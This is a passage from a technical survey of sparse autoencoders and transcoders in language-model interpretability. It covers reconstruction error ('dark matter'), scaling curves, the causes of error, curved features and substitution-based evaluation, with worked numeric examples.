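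If a network stores features this way in thousands of dimensions, each feature corresponds to a direction that involves many units, and the directions overlap. A sparse dictionary with more entries than dimensions is a natural way to find them. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used one to extract many interpretable components from a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The following year, some of the same researchers at the AI company Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

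### Encoder, decoder and error

The 1996 method searches for the best strengths separately for every image. A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) replaces this search with a single calculation. Its encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a coefficient for each of its m dictionary entries, or latents:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

This is a linear-nonlinear model with half-wave rectification, much like the standard description of a simple cell. The decoder then adds up the latents' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its coefficient, and a constant vector c:

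x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used for Claude 3 Sonnet, training adjusts all the weights to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₘ‖dₘ‖)

where ‖v‖ is the length of a vector v. As in 1996, one term measures the error and the other penalises the total strength. Many newer dictionaries control the number of active latents more directly. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each latent and pays a penalty for each latent that exceeds its threshold.

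Two numbers describe the result. **L0** is the average number of latents with nonzero coefficients per activation vector. The **fraction of variance unexplained** (FVU) is

FVU = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the mean activation vector. It needs no correction for noise, because the network computes the same vector whenever it receives the same text.

For example, suppose a dictionary for two-dimensional activation vectors has three latents with the directions d₁ = (0.8, 0.6), d₂ = (−1, 0) and d₃ = (0, −1). The encoder uses these directions as its weights, and all the constants are zero.

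| Activation vector | Coefficients | Approximation | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 7, 0, 0 | (5.6, 4.2) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1 |
| (−5, 0) | 0, 5, 0 | (−5, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, −5) | 0, 0, 5 | (0, −5) | (0, 0) | 0 |

For the vector (5, 5), the encoder gives the first latent 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. The other two latents get −5, which rectification sets to zero. The approximation is 7d₁, which leaves a residual of (−0.6, 0.8). Each vector uses one latent, so L0 is 1. The three vectors average to zero and have squared lengths of 50, 25 and 25, so if they are equally common, the FVU is 1/100, or 1 percent.

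Two latents could rebuild (5, 5) exactly, with coefficients of 25/3 for d₁ and 5/3 for d₂. With λ = 1, the loss would be 0 for the error plus 10 for the coefficients, compared with 1 + 7 = 8 for the one-latent description. Because training minimizes the loss, it favors the one-latent description despite its error. Sparse dictionaries leave some error by design, so an FVU means little without the L0.

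### Three measurements with one name

Interpretability researchers have used "dark matter" to mean several things, as have neuroscientists, some of whom used it for silent neurons. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah applied it to features too rare for a dictionary to find. A dictionary with 13 million latents had entries for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude had also learned about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah estimated that there were at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary had found.

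That is a count of features, which is a poor guide to variance. Suppose a rare feature is active on one token in ten million and accounts for a tenth of the variance on that token. A million such features would together account for only 1 percent of the total variance. Most published figures for dark matter measure one of three other quantities.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses "dark matter" to mean unexplained activation variance, which is measured by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. All three explained at least 65 percent of the variance with fewer than 300 latents active per token, so the FVU was at most 35 percent.

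The largest dictionary had far fewer working latents than its size suggests. About 65 percent of its latents were "dead", meaning they never became active over a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2 percent in the smallest dictionary. This left about 12 million working latents in the largest and 1 million in the smallest, a twelvefold difference instead of the nominal 32-fold. Templeton and colleagues gave the same lower bound on explained variance for all three dictionaries, so the bound doesn't show how much the extra latents helped.

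**Influence that passes through errors.** An SAE copies a layer's activation vector, so it does not describe how the layer computed that vector. A **transcoder** is a sparse dictionary for that computation. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) explains that researchers train a transcoder to reproduce a component's output from its input. The component is usually a layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of units that processes each token's vector separately.

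Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent reads its input at one layer but can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a(j) is the list of coefficients at layer j and D(j→k) holds the directions that these latents write to layer k, the reconstructed MLP output at layer k is

ŷ(k) = D(1→k)·a(1) + D(2→k)·a(2) + … + D(k→k)·a(k)

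For a particular prompt, they drew a graph in which arrows run from the prompt's tokens through the active latents to the network's output. Each arrow's weight is the direct effect of one node on another. The transcoder is not exact, so they added its errors as extra nodes. Latents receive arrows from earlier nodes, but error nodes receive none, so the graph shows the errors' effects but not their causes.

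Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on these errors, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines both. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt's tokens to the output that travels along paths without error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's incoming influence that comes from non-error nodes, averaged across nodes and weighted by how much each node affects the output.

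| Transcoder, 10 million latents, 18-layer model | Replacement | Completeness | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate one for each layer | 0.37 | 0.78 | 3.7 |
| Cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 | 2.3 |

With the cross-layer transcoder, 39 percent of the influence therefore involved errors, compared with 63 percent for the per-layer ones. Most of this improvement probably comes from shorter paths. If a fraction q of the influence on every node comes from nodes other than errors, the share that involves no errors over L steps is about q^L. This gives 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 for the per-layer transcoders and 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 for the cross-layer one, close to the measured scores. If the cross-layer paths had been as long as the per-layer ones, the formula would give 0.44.

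Shorter paths are an advantage only if the network itself takes that few steps. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the per-layer graph contained a seven-step chain consisting entirely of Copenhagen latents, while the cross-layer graph collapsed them all into the first layer. They consider this easier to read but warn that it can misrepresent the mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that in a small logical network whose true workings are known, a cross-layer transcoder could rewrite a computation of several steps as a sum of one-step computations, and that common sparsity penalties encouraged this. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary, but part of the rise from 0.37 to 0.61 may come from simplifying the computation rather than capturing more of it.

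Newer transcoders also have replacement scores around 0.6. *Cross-Layer TopK* compared four ways of deciding which latents may be active, using the same 100 prompts for each. Letting all layers share a budget of 360 active latents per token gave the best replacement score, 0.617, while choosing latents separately in each layer gave 0.577. Their completeness scores were 0.90 and 0.89, respectively. The 2025 scores came from other dictionaries and prompts, so the small difference between 0.617 and the earlier 0.61 doesn't measure progress. A JumpReLU transcoder had the second-best replacement score even though its FVU was the worst of the four. It had 452 active latents per token, which gave influence more paths that avoid errors.

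In a companion paper, Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders to study Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Shi and colleagues note that Lindsey's team based this figure on their own judgement and called it difficult to quantify.

Errors are only one reason a prompt can remain unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the graph's nodes on the scrambled tokens were errors, so the researchers could not trace what led the model to refuse. They also describe a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph linked the answer "B" to latents active on the correct option, but did not show how the model recognised that option as correct. That step depended on attention, the mechanism by which a network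 draws information from earlier tokens. The method treats the attention pattern as given, so even a transcoder with no error would not have explained the step.

| Quantity | A share of what? | Network | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation variance | Squared distance of activation vectors from their mean | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | At most 35% |
| Influence through errors | Weighted paths from prompt to output | 18-layer model, cross-layer transcoder | 39% |
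| Unexplained prompts | Prompts the researchers tried | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 75% |

Ranking the table's entries or averaging its last column would be misleading, because no formula converts one percentage into another, even for the same network. In the two-dimensional example, the error for (5, 5) is only 2 percent of the vector's squared length. But a later unit with the weights (−0.6, 0.8) would lose its entire signal, because it would receive an input of 1 from the true vector and 0 from the approximation.

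### How the error shrinks as dictionaries grow

A larger dictionary can hold more specific latents, so the error should fall as the number of latents rises. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how quickly this happens. Engels and colleagues report that a power law plus a constant fitted their results best:

error = A + B·n^(−α)

Here n is the number of latents in the dictionary. As the dictionary grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, which would leave only the constant A. Gao and colleagues speculated that the constant reflects a part of the activations with no sparse structure, such as random noise.

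Shi and colleagues tested this idea by training dictionaries on random Gaussian data, which contain no sparse features to find. The exponent α was about 0.04 for the random data and 0.26 for GPT-2 small, an early language model. Doubling the number of latents therefore shrinks the variable part of the error by about 3 percent for random data and 16 percent for GPT-2 small. If part of a network's activity behaves like the random data, enlarging the dictionary will hardly reduce the error from that part.

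Engels and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to published dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with openly available weights. They chose dictionaries with an L0 of about 60. The fitted curve, as Shi and colleagues give it, is

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708·n^(−0.317)

| Number of latents | Shrinking part | FVU |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.31 |
| 131,072 | 0.065 | 0.25 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.22 |
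| 1,073,741,824 (extrapolated) | 0.004 | 0.19 |

Each eightfold increase in dictionary size roughly halves the shrinking part. At a million latents, the curve is within about 3 percentage points of the constant. If the curve continued to hold, a dictionary a thousand times larger would explain only another 3 percent of the variance.

Templeton and colleagues found a power law and did not report a constant. This doesn't contradict the other results, because they plotted the training loss, which includes the sparsity penalty, against computing power. Over a limited range, a power law with a small constant can also look much like one without.

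### Why the floor is not a proof

The 18.6 percent is extrapolated from dictionaries that all have a larger error, so it depends on the choice of formula. A power law with no constant, drawn through the first and third rows of the table, gives an FVU of 0.26 for 131,072 latents, where the fitted curve gives 0.25. For a billion latents, it gives 0.12 instead of 0.19, and it continues towards zero. A curve with a floor of 0.15 through the same two points would differ from the fitted curve by only half a percentage point between them. The measurements may well be precise enough to favour the published curve in the range where dictionaries exist, but curves that nearly coincide there can still have very different limits.

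The random-data experiment adds another reason for caution. With its exponent of 0.04, the error would fall by only 15 percent as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to a million latents, so it would be easy to mistake part of that error for a constant.

Even if the floor is real, it is specific to one kind of dictionary at one L0. The activation vectors in these experiments have fewer than 5,000 dimensions, so a dictionary could rebuild every vector exactly if several thousand latents could be active at once, just as two latents were enough for (5, 5). That description would be about as long as the activation vector and no easier to read. The fitted floor is therefore better understood as the estimated error that remains when each vector is described with about 60 latents than as a share of the network's activity that nobody can explain.

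Superposition doesn't imply such a floor either. When a network packs n directions of length 1 into m dimensions, with n greater than m, the directions must overlap. The squared overlaps, counted in both directions for every pair, add up to at least

n(n − m)/m

For three directions in a plane, the minimum is 1.5, and in the example the total is 2, so a linear readout picks up false signals. But the encoder in the example set those signals to zero, and the dictionary still rebuilt two of the three vectors exactly. Shi and colleagues note more generally that this bound applies to linear readouts of the features, so it cannot establish a minimum error for a nonlinear autoencoder.

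A curve from one layer of one model may also not hold for other layers or models. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained JumpReLU dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen3 family of models. For the smallest model, they trained dictionaries at every layer on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, which is the running total to which both outputs are added. Their dictionaries had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, far fewer than the largest dictionaries of 2024, and target L0s of 80 or 160.

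Doubling the L0 made little difference to the average explained variance across layers. Nearly all the dictionaries explained a substantial share of the variance. The exception was the 65,000-latent dictionary for the attention output of layer 2, which explained relatively little at both L0 settings. He and colleagues suspect that the larger dictionary was harder to train there. Based on the Gemma curve, the same increase in size would lower the FVU from 0.31 to 0.27, but that curve describes well-trained dictionaries, and a poorly trained larger dictionary can explain less variance than a smaller one.

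## What is the dictionaries' reconstruction error made of?

A dictionary may reconstruct activations imperfectly because it was poorly trained, because it has too few latents to hold every feature, or because the activations contain something that no short sum of fixed directions can describe. Better training would reduce the first kind of error and more latents would reduce the second, but the third would need another kind of description. Engels and colleagues tried to tell these causes apart by checking how much of the error they could predict from the activation vector.

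### Splitting the error in two

They used published dictionaries for three open language models: Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage, which are easier to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activation vectors per layer. They fitted linear regressions to 150,000 of these and tested the regressions on the rest.

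Let x be an activation vector and e = x − x̂ the dictionary's error. One regression predicts the squared length of the error, and the other predicts the whole error vector:

‖e‖² ≈ a·x + constant

e ≈ B·x + constant

The regression for squared length explained 70 to 95 percent of the variance, depending on the dictionary. The regression for the error vector explained 15 to 72 percent, with lower scores for dictionaries that had more latents or more of them active at once.

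The second regression splits the error into a predictable part, B·x, and a remainder. Engels and colleagues looked most closely at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. In both, the remainder hardly shrank as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0. In some other layers it shrank a little. In a layer-20 dictionary with about 16,000 latents, the two parts were roughly equal. Combining this split with the fitted curve for that layer gives a rough breakdown of the error.

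| Number of latents | Predictable part | Remainder | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 15.5% | 15.5% | 31% |
| 1,048,576 | 6.5% | 15.5% | 22% |
| Limit of the fitted curve | 3% | 15.5% | 18.5% |

Engels and colleagues explain the split by modeling the error as three parts: features the dictionary hasn't learned, a dense component spread over too many directions for a sparse sum to capture, and error the dictionary introduces by getting learned features slightly wrong. They suggest that the predictable part of the error is mostly unlearned features and the dense component, and that the rest is mostly introduced error. If so, the smallest dictionary in the table loses about 12.5 percent of the variance to unlearned features, 3 percent to the dense component and 15.5 percent to introduced error.

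They trained a new dictionary on each part to see whether the two differ in kind. The new dictionaries left 54 percent of the variance unexplained in the predictable part and 59 percent in the remainder. A language model then wrote descriptions of 1,000 latents from each dictionary and used them to predict when the latents would be active. Its predictions were about 5 percentage points better for the predictable part.

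Both differences are in the expected direction but small. If the predictable part were mostly ordinary sparse features, one might expect a new dictionary to capture more than 46 percent of it. But training lasted only about 100 million tokens, so a feature active on one token in ten million would have appeared about ten times.

### Why a predictable error need not be a missed feature

Suppose a dictionary contains every feature but makes every coefficient 10 percent too small. Its error is then 0.1x, which a linear map predicts perfectly even though no feature is missing. The error's squared length would be predictable too, because Engels and colleagues found that a linear regression predicts the squared length of x almost perfectly. A linear map could also predict a dense component confined to its own dimensions, though not necessarily that component's squared length.

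The remainder, which is the part of the error x − x̂ that a linear map can't predict from the activation vector x, doesn't have to consist of the dictionary's mistakes either. A linear map can predict x from itself perfectly, so whatever it misses in the error, it also misses in the dictionary's output x̂, with the sign reversed. The remainder is therefore exactly the part of x̂ that isn't a linear function of x, up to that sign. A sparse autoencoder has to be nonlinear to switch its latents on and off, and this nonlinearity can leave a remainder even if the dictionary's only fault is a missing feature.

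In the earlier example of superposition, one number, h = f₁ − f₂, carries two rarely active features. A dictionary that has learned only f₁ makes an error of −f₂. If the two features are independent and have equal variance, a linear map from h recovers only half of the variance of f₂. The other half counts as remainder, even though the whole error comes from an unlearned feature.

Simulations by Engels and colleagues support their interpretation under some conditions but not others. In one, they used a dictionary's reconstructions as artificial activations, so that they knew all the features. They hid some of the latents and added noise to the input to imitate a dense component, or to the output to imitate introduced error. Their estimates of these two parts correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the noise they had added. In another simulation, they built activations from 100,000 random directions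 in 4,000 dimensions. The method failed there even without noise, because its estimate changed with the number of hidden features when it should have stayed constant. They suspect that random directions lack some structure that real features have. Trusting the split therefore requires assuming that a network's features resemble the latents researchers have already found.

Shi and colleagues also warn that the R² for the error vector is an average over its coordinates. If a regression explains 20 percent of a coordinate with variance 9 and 90 percent of one with variance 1, the average is 55 percent, but the regression explains only 27 percent of the total variance. The published range of 15 to 72 percent may therefore not be the share of the error that is predictable.

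### Faults in the fitting

The penalty used to train many sparse autoencoders makes their coefficients too small. Take a vector that consists of one feature of strength a, and a latent with exactly the right direction of length 1. Training minimises

(a − f)² + λf

where f is the coefficient. The minimum is at f = a − λ/2. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 5 gets a coefficient of 4.5 and one of strength 1 gets 0.5. This is called shrinkage.

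Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, removed the shrinkage that the sparsity penalty causes in the coefficients. They split the encoder into a part that decides which latents are active and a part that sets the size of their coefficients, and applied the penalty only to the first. On their measure of bias, where 1 means none, these gated autoencoders scored about 1 and ordinary ones scored lower, especially with a strong penalty. The gated version also needed only half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction. Scaling up the coefficients of an ordinary autoencoder worked less well, since the penalty can also distort the learned directions.

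TopK autoencoders have no such penalty. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) kept the active latents fixed and searched for the coefficients that gave the best reconstruction. These coefficients were larger on average than the original ones for autoencoders trained with the penalty, but not for TopK autoencoders.

Engels and colleagues studied TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries, so shrinkage should matter little in their results. They found that reconstructions from Gemma Scope, Google's collection of dictionaries for Gemma 2, were about 10 percent shorter than the activation vectors, but even if all of this were shrinkage, it would account for an error of only 0.1², or 1 percent of the squared length. It may not be shrinkage at all, because a reconstruction that leaves out a perpendicular piece with 19 percent of the squared length is also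 10 percent shorter (√0.81 = 0.9). Shrinkage would also make the predicted error point along x, but the cosine between them was only about 0.5.

Dead latents, which never become active, make a dictionary behave like a smaller one. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of latents died without precautions. They started the encoder with the same directions as the decoder and added a term to the training loss that makes dead latents help reconstruct the remaining error. With these changes, only 7 percent died in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. By an estimate from the Gemma curve, the FVU would rise from about 22 to 26 percent if 90 percent of a million latents died and the rest worked as well as a dictionary of their own size. Dead latents therefore waste computing power but don't explain most of the error.

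An encoder can also activate the wrong latents. In the earlier two-dimensional example, reconstructing the vector (5, 5) exactly requires both d₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and d₂ = (−1, 0). The encoder never activates d₂, because d₂ points away from the vector. A step-by-step search would first subtract 7d₁ and then add d₂, which points partly toward what is left. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoders of the layer-20 dictionaries with such a search, keeping the decoders and the number of active latents the same. The total FVU fell by 3 to 5 percent and the remainder barely changed. So if the remainder is introduced error, a poor choice of latents is not its main source, although the search they used is greedy and may not find the best combination.

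Short training may matter more for the apparent floor. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that Google trained its Gemma Scope dictionaries with up to 16,000 latents on 4 billion tokens, and those with a million latents on 16 billion. The largest dictionaries had about 64 times as many latents but only four times as much training. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as n^0.6 to n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. At that rate, the largest dictionaries would need 12 to 15 times as many tokens. If the smaller dictionaries had only just converged, the largest ones stopped well short of convergence, and some of the flattening in the curve comes from the training schedule.

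### Features too rare to learn

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give a simple account of why dictionaries miss rare features. Suppose each feature is either present or absent, and feature i is present on a fraction pᵢ of tokens. Without a latent, it costs 1 whenever it appears. With a latent, it costs only the sparsity penalty λ. A dictionary with N latents then does best by learning the N most common features. If the frequencies fall as

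pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α)

the cost of the features left out falls as N^−α. This matches the power law that researchers observe, apart from the constant.

According to Shi and colleagues, Leask and colleagues added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one that had no close match for them. The smaller dictionary's mean squared error fell by about 10 percent, which is direct evidence that this dictionary had missed something more latents could capture.

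Large dictionaries fail on the same tokens as small ones, which missing features don't easily explain. Engels and colleagues found that multiplying each token's squared error in a smaller dictionary by a single constant predicted much of the variation in a larger dictionary's errors. If a token's error came from one missing feature, it should drop sharply once a larger dictionary learned that feature. The pattern fits better with an error that extra latents barely reduce, such as a dense component. It could also arise if some tokens contain many rare features, of which a larger dictionary learns only a few. Later tokens in a passage are also harder to reconstruct, and Gao and colleagues suspect this is because their activation vectors carry more features.

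### Variation spread over many directions

A dictionary can contain all the right directions and still discard a dense component. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) sets out a simplified model in which an activation vector is

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is a single stable direction, and g is Gaussian variation spread evenly over many other directions. All the directions are perpendicular to one another, and the dictionary contains them all.

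If a = b = 3 and g has 100 directions, the two components have the same average squared length, 9, but the dense one has a typical strength of only 0.3 along each of its directions. A penalty with λ = 1 moves each coefficient toward zero by up to 0.5. The coefficient of v₁ falls from 3 to 2.5, while at least nine tenths of the dense component's coefficients fall to zero, so the dictionary loses nearly all of that component.

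Adding latents doesn't reduce the error much when the variation has no preferred directions, as the earlier comparison between random Gaussian data and GPT-2 small showed. Gao and colleagues used random vectors with about as many dimensions as GPT-2 small's activations, so the number of dimensions alone doesn't explain the difference in scaling exponents (−0.04 for the Gaussian data, −0.26 for GPT-2 small). This control shows how noise in a network would behave, but not whether any network contains such noise.

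Their results for GPT-4 give some indirect evidence that a network does contain something like noise. The floor in their fit depends on the number k of active latents:

floor = 0.27 · k^−0.085

The error floor comes out at 0.20 with 32 active latents and 0.16 with 512, so using sixteen times as many lowers it by only a fifth. If most of this error came from features that each need two or three latents instead of one, the floor should fall faster. We would expect a slow decline if the error came from variation spread thinly over hundreds of directions.

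### Circles and curves

Some features need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues found that language models represent days, months and years as circles, each in a two-dimensional plane. A few latents pointing in different directions within the plane can rebuild every point on a circle exactly, as long as two of them can be active at once. But the sparsity penalty may favour many latents that each cover a short arc, so that only one is active for each point.

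The error of that arrangement is easy to work out. If n latents point in evenly spaced directions and only the nearest is active, the average squared error, as a share of the squared radius, is

½ · [1 − sin(2π/n) / (2π/n)]

This gives an error of 18 percent for 4 latents, 5 percent for 8 and 0.6 percent for 24. Doubling the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter. For a sphere whose surface has D dimensions, the error with n latents falls roughly as n^(−2/D), which is much slower when D is large.

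Michaud and colleagues worry that common features of this kind could take up latents that would otherwise go to rare ones. If the error on a common feature falls more slowly, as latents are added, than the error from missing features, the dictionary can reduce its total error more by continuing to divide up the common feature. In one of their simulations, one such feature took up so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

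It isn't clear that this happens in real dictionaries. The simulation used α = 0.5, and by the one-latent calculation a feature would then need more than four dimensions to cause this problem, so a circle would be harmless. Michaud and colleagues also trained small autoencoders on artificial features that varied in strength as well as direction, and these autoencoders stopped dividing up the feature early on. However, Shi and colleagues report that Bhalla and colleagues (2026) found something closer to the worrying case in Llama 3.1 8B, where five kinds of dictionary kept using extra latents for a curved feature well beyond the number of dimensions it occupied.

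A 2026 report by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, also described in the survey, gives another example of a curved feature. They found that a language model's activation vector moves along a curve as the model's count of characters rises. A dictionary can approximate the curve with a series of latents, each active for a range of counts. None of these latents represents the count itself, so even a good reconstruction would obscure the simple variable that the curve represents.

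### Does curvature explain the floor?

Zaher and colleagues tested whether the shape of the activations could explain why some layers are harder to reconstruct than others. They measured the error of 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They used separate text to estimate each layer's curvature and its intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which activation vectors vary locally. Layers differed in how quickly the error fell as dictionary size increased, and curvature alone accounted for 98 percent of these differences in the 2B model and 93 percent in the 9B model. The shape estimates were also better than layer depth at predicting the results for blocks of layers left out of the fit.

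These estimates of curvature may partly measure something other than curvature. One of them compares how much variation a fixed number of directions misses among a vector's 30 nearest neighbours and among its 200 nearest. Zaher and colleagues set the number of directions by the local intrinsic dimension, which was about 15 to 26 in the layers they examined most closely. Twenty directions will capture most of the variation among 30 points and much less among 200, even if the data are flat but noisy. A layer with a large dense component could therefore look curved.

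Zaher and colleagues avoided this problem by using artificial data. They built 150 shapes with 4 to 16 intrinsic dimensions in a 128-dimensional space, varying dimension and curvature independently, and trained dictionaries with 32 active latents on each. Among shapes with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension explained 82 percent of the variation in how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature explained 9 percent. Curvature explained 51 percent of the variation in the error left by the largest dictionary, and dimension explained 23 percent. The dictionaries reconstructed flat shapes almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because 32 active latents are more than enough to span a flat 16-dimensional space. The experiment shows that curvature can leave a sizeable error in noiseless data.

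In the real models, Zaher and colleagues could estimate a floor for only six layers, three in each model. In both models, layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension had higher floors. A random order would match in both models one time in 36. This is suggestive, but curvature and dimension put the layers in the same order, so the result doesn't show which of them matters.

Zaher and colleagues mainly conclude that larger dictionaries reduce the error from curvature only slowly over the range of sizes that researchers can train. By the one-latent calculation, halving the error on a surface with 20 dimensions takes about a thousand times as many latents. Their appendix makes the less plausible claim that, when few latents are active, curvature leaves an error that no number of latents can remove. This is too strong. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could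 reconstruct any vector with one active latent, by having latents that point in every direction. On the circle, the error falls towards zero as latents are added, even with only one active. Curvature could thus set a practical floor on the error, even though a large enough dictionary could in theory get below it.

### What would reduce the rest?

Larger dictionaries with enough training should recover more rare features, and better training methods already prevent most shrinkage and dead latents. But neither offers an efficient way to describe a dense component or a curved surface with many dimensions. Looking at neighbouring parts of the network helps only a little. Engels and colleagues tried to predict the layer-20 error using dictionaries for the components that feed into that layer, and each dictionary explained 6 to 10 percent of the error.

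They suggest adding a dense side channel to the dictionary, which would carry a small number of directions without a sparsity penalty. This would lower the error, but not necessarily improve our understanding of the network. For example, adding their linear map B·x to the output of the 16,384-latent dictionary would cut its FVU from about 31 to 15.5 percent, but the map is a matrix with nearly 13 million entries that nobody has interpreted. A channel with only a few directions would at least be small enough to study.

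Features with several dimensions are more promising. A single unit with two coefficients could represent the whole circle of months, replacing a set of latents that each cover part of the year. Such a unit would reduce the error and be easier to understand, provided researchers can find the right plane without knowing in advance that the feature is a circle.

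## Does explained variance measure what matters to the network?

The fraction of variance unexplained weights each part of a dictionary's error by its size. But a network may rely on a small part of its activation vector and barely use a large part, and researchers have found examples of both. A dictionary can therefore have a low error and still lose something the network needs, or have a high error that hardly affects the network.

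### The substitution test

Researchers can measure how much a reconstruction error affects the network's predictions by running the network up to one layer, replacing the activation vector x with the dictionary's reconstruction x̂, and then running the remaining layers. They compare the resulting predictions with the network's usual ones. The standard measure for a language model is its loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next in the text.

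Substitution usually raises the loss. To put the rise on a scale, researchers also measure the loss after wiping out the activation vector altogether:

loss recovered = (wiped loss − substituted loss) / (wiped loss − original loss)

Researchers can erase the vector by setting it to zero (zero ablation) or replacing it with the average activation vector (mean ablation). Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and substitution raises it to 3.3.

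| Baseline | Loss with the vector wiped out | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 13.0 | 97% |
| Mean ablation | 6.0 | 90% |

The same dictionary is used in both rows. It scores higher against zeros because a vector of zeros is further from what the later layers normally receive, and so does more damage. Shi and colleagues note that published studies use both baselines, which makes their scores hard to compare. Even with a score of 97 percent, the model can lose real ability. A rise of 0.3 in loss means that the model typically gives the correct token 26 percent less probability than before (e^−0.3 = 0.74).

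The loss also ignores changes among the wrong tokens. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two wrong ones 0.4 and 0.1, and substitution swaps the last two, the loss stays the same. The **KL divergence** compares all the probabilities:

KL = Σ p·log(p/q)

Here p is a token's probability before the substitution and q is its probability afterwards. The substitution gives a KL divergence of 0.42, which would be zero only if the predictions were identical.

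Explained variance and these scores can move in opposite directions. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, reports that larger models can have higher explained variance than smaller ones with the same number of active latents, even though substituting the reconstructions for the activations does more damage. It attributes this to the larger models' activations having more variance. If the variance quadruples and the squared error doubles, the fraction of variance unexplained halves.

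### Worse than a random error

In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether replacing activations with a dictionary's reconstructions changes a network's output more than expected for errors of that size. In GPT-2 small, Gurnee compared each reconstruction with a random vector at the same distance from the true activation vector. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the output 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, measured by KL divergence. For dictionaries of attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

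Gurnee ruled out two simple explanations for the gap. Reconstructed vectors tend to be too short, but this shrinkage did not explain the gap. The gap also remained when Gurnee replaced the vector of a single token, so it doesn't depend on errors building up over a passage. Gurnee called the errors pathological, a description that Engels and colleagues repeat. Another researcher got mixed results when trying the test on the first two layers of GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, also a small language model. In one attention layer, random errors were unusually damaging.

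The comparison with random vectors may be too lenient. GPT-2 small's activation vectors have 768 dimensions. Suppose the later layers respond equally to 100 directions and are unaffected by the rest. A random error then has on average 13 percent of its squared length in those 100 directions. A dictionary's error consists largely of pieces of real activation vectors, which are more likely to lie in directions the network uses. If 40 percent of its squared length lies there, it will change the output about three times as much as a random error of the same size, which is within Gurnee's range.

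If this account is right, the gap could arise without any special fault in the dictionaries. Testing random errors that are spread across directions in the same way as real activations would show how much of the gap remains.

### A large direction that does little

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, built the substitution test into the training itself. Their end-to-end dictionaries minimise

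KL(original output, output after substitution) + λ · (sum of the coefficients)

This loss doesn't reward the dictionary for copying the activation vector. A second version of the loss also penalises differences between the original and altered activations at later layers. The table compares three dictionaries for layer 6 of GPT-2 small.

| Trained to match | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Rise in loss |
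|---|---|---|---|
| The activation vector | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The output-trained dictionary needed only 40 percent as many active latents as the ordinary one for about the same damage, but its reconstructions were very poor by the usual standard. Excluding the first token of each text, they were on average 31 percent as long as the true vectors, which implies an error of at least 0.69², or 48 percent of the squared length. The shorter length did little harm because the network rescales its activation vectors before each layer uses them.

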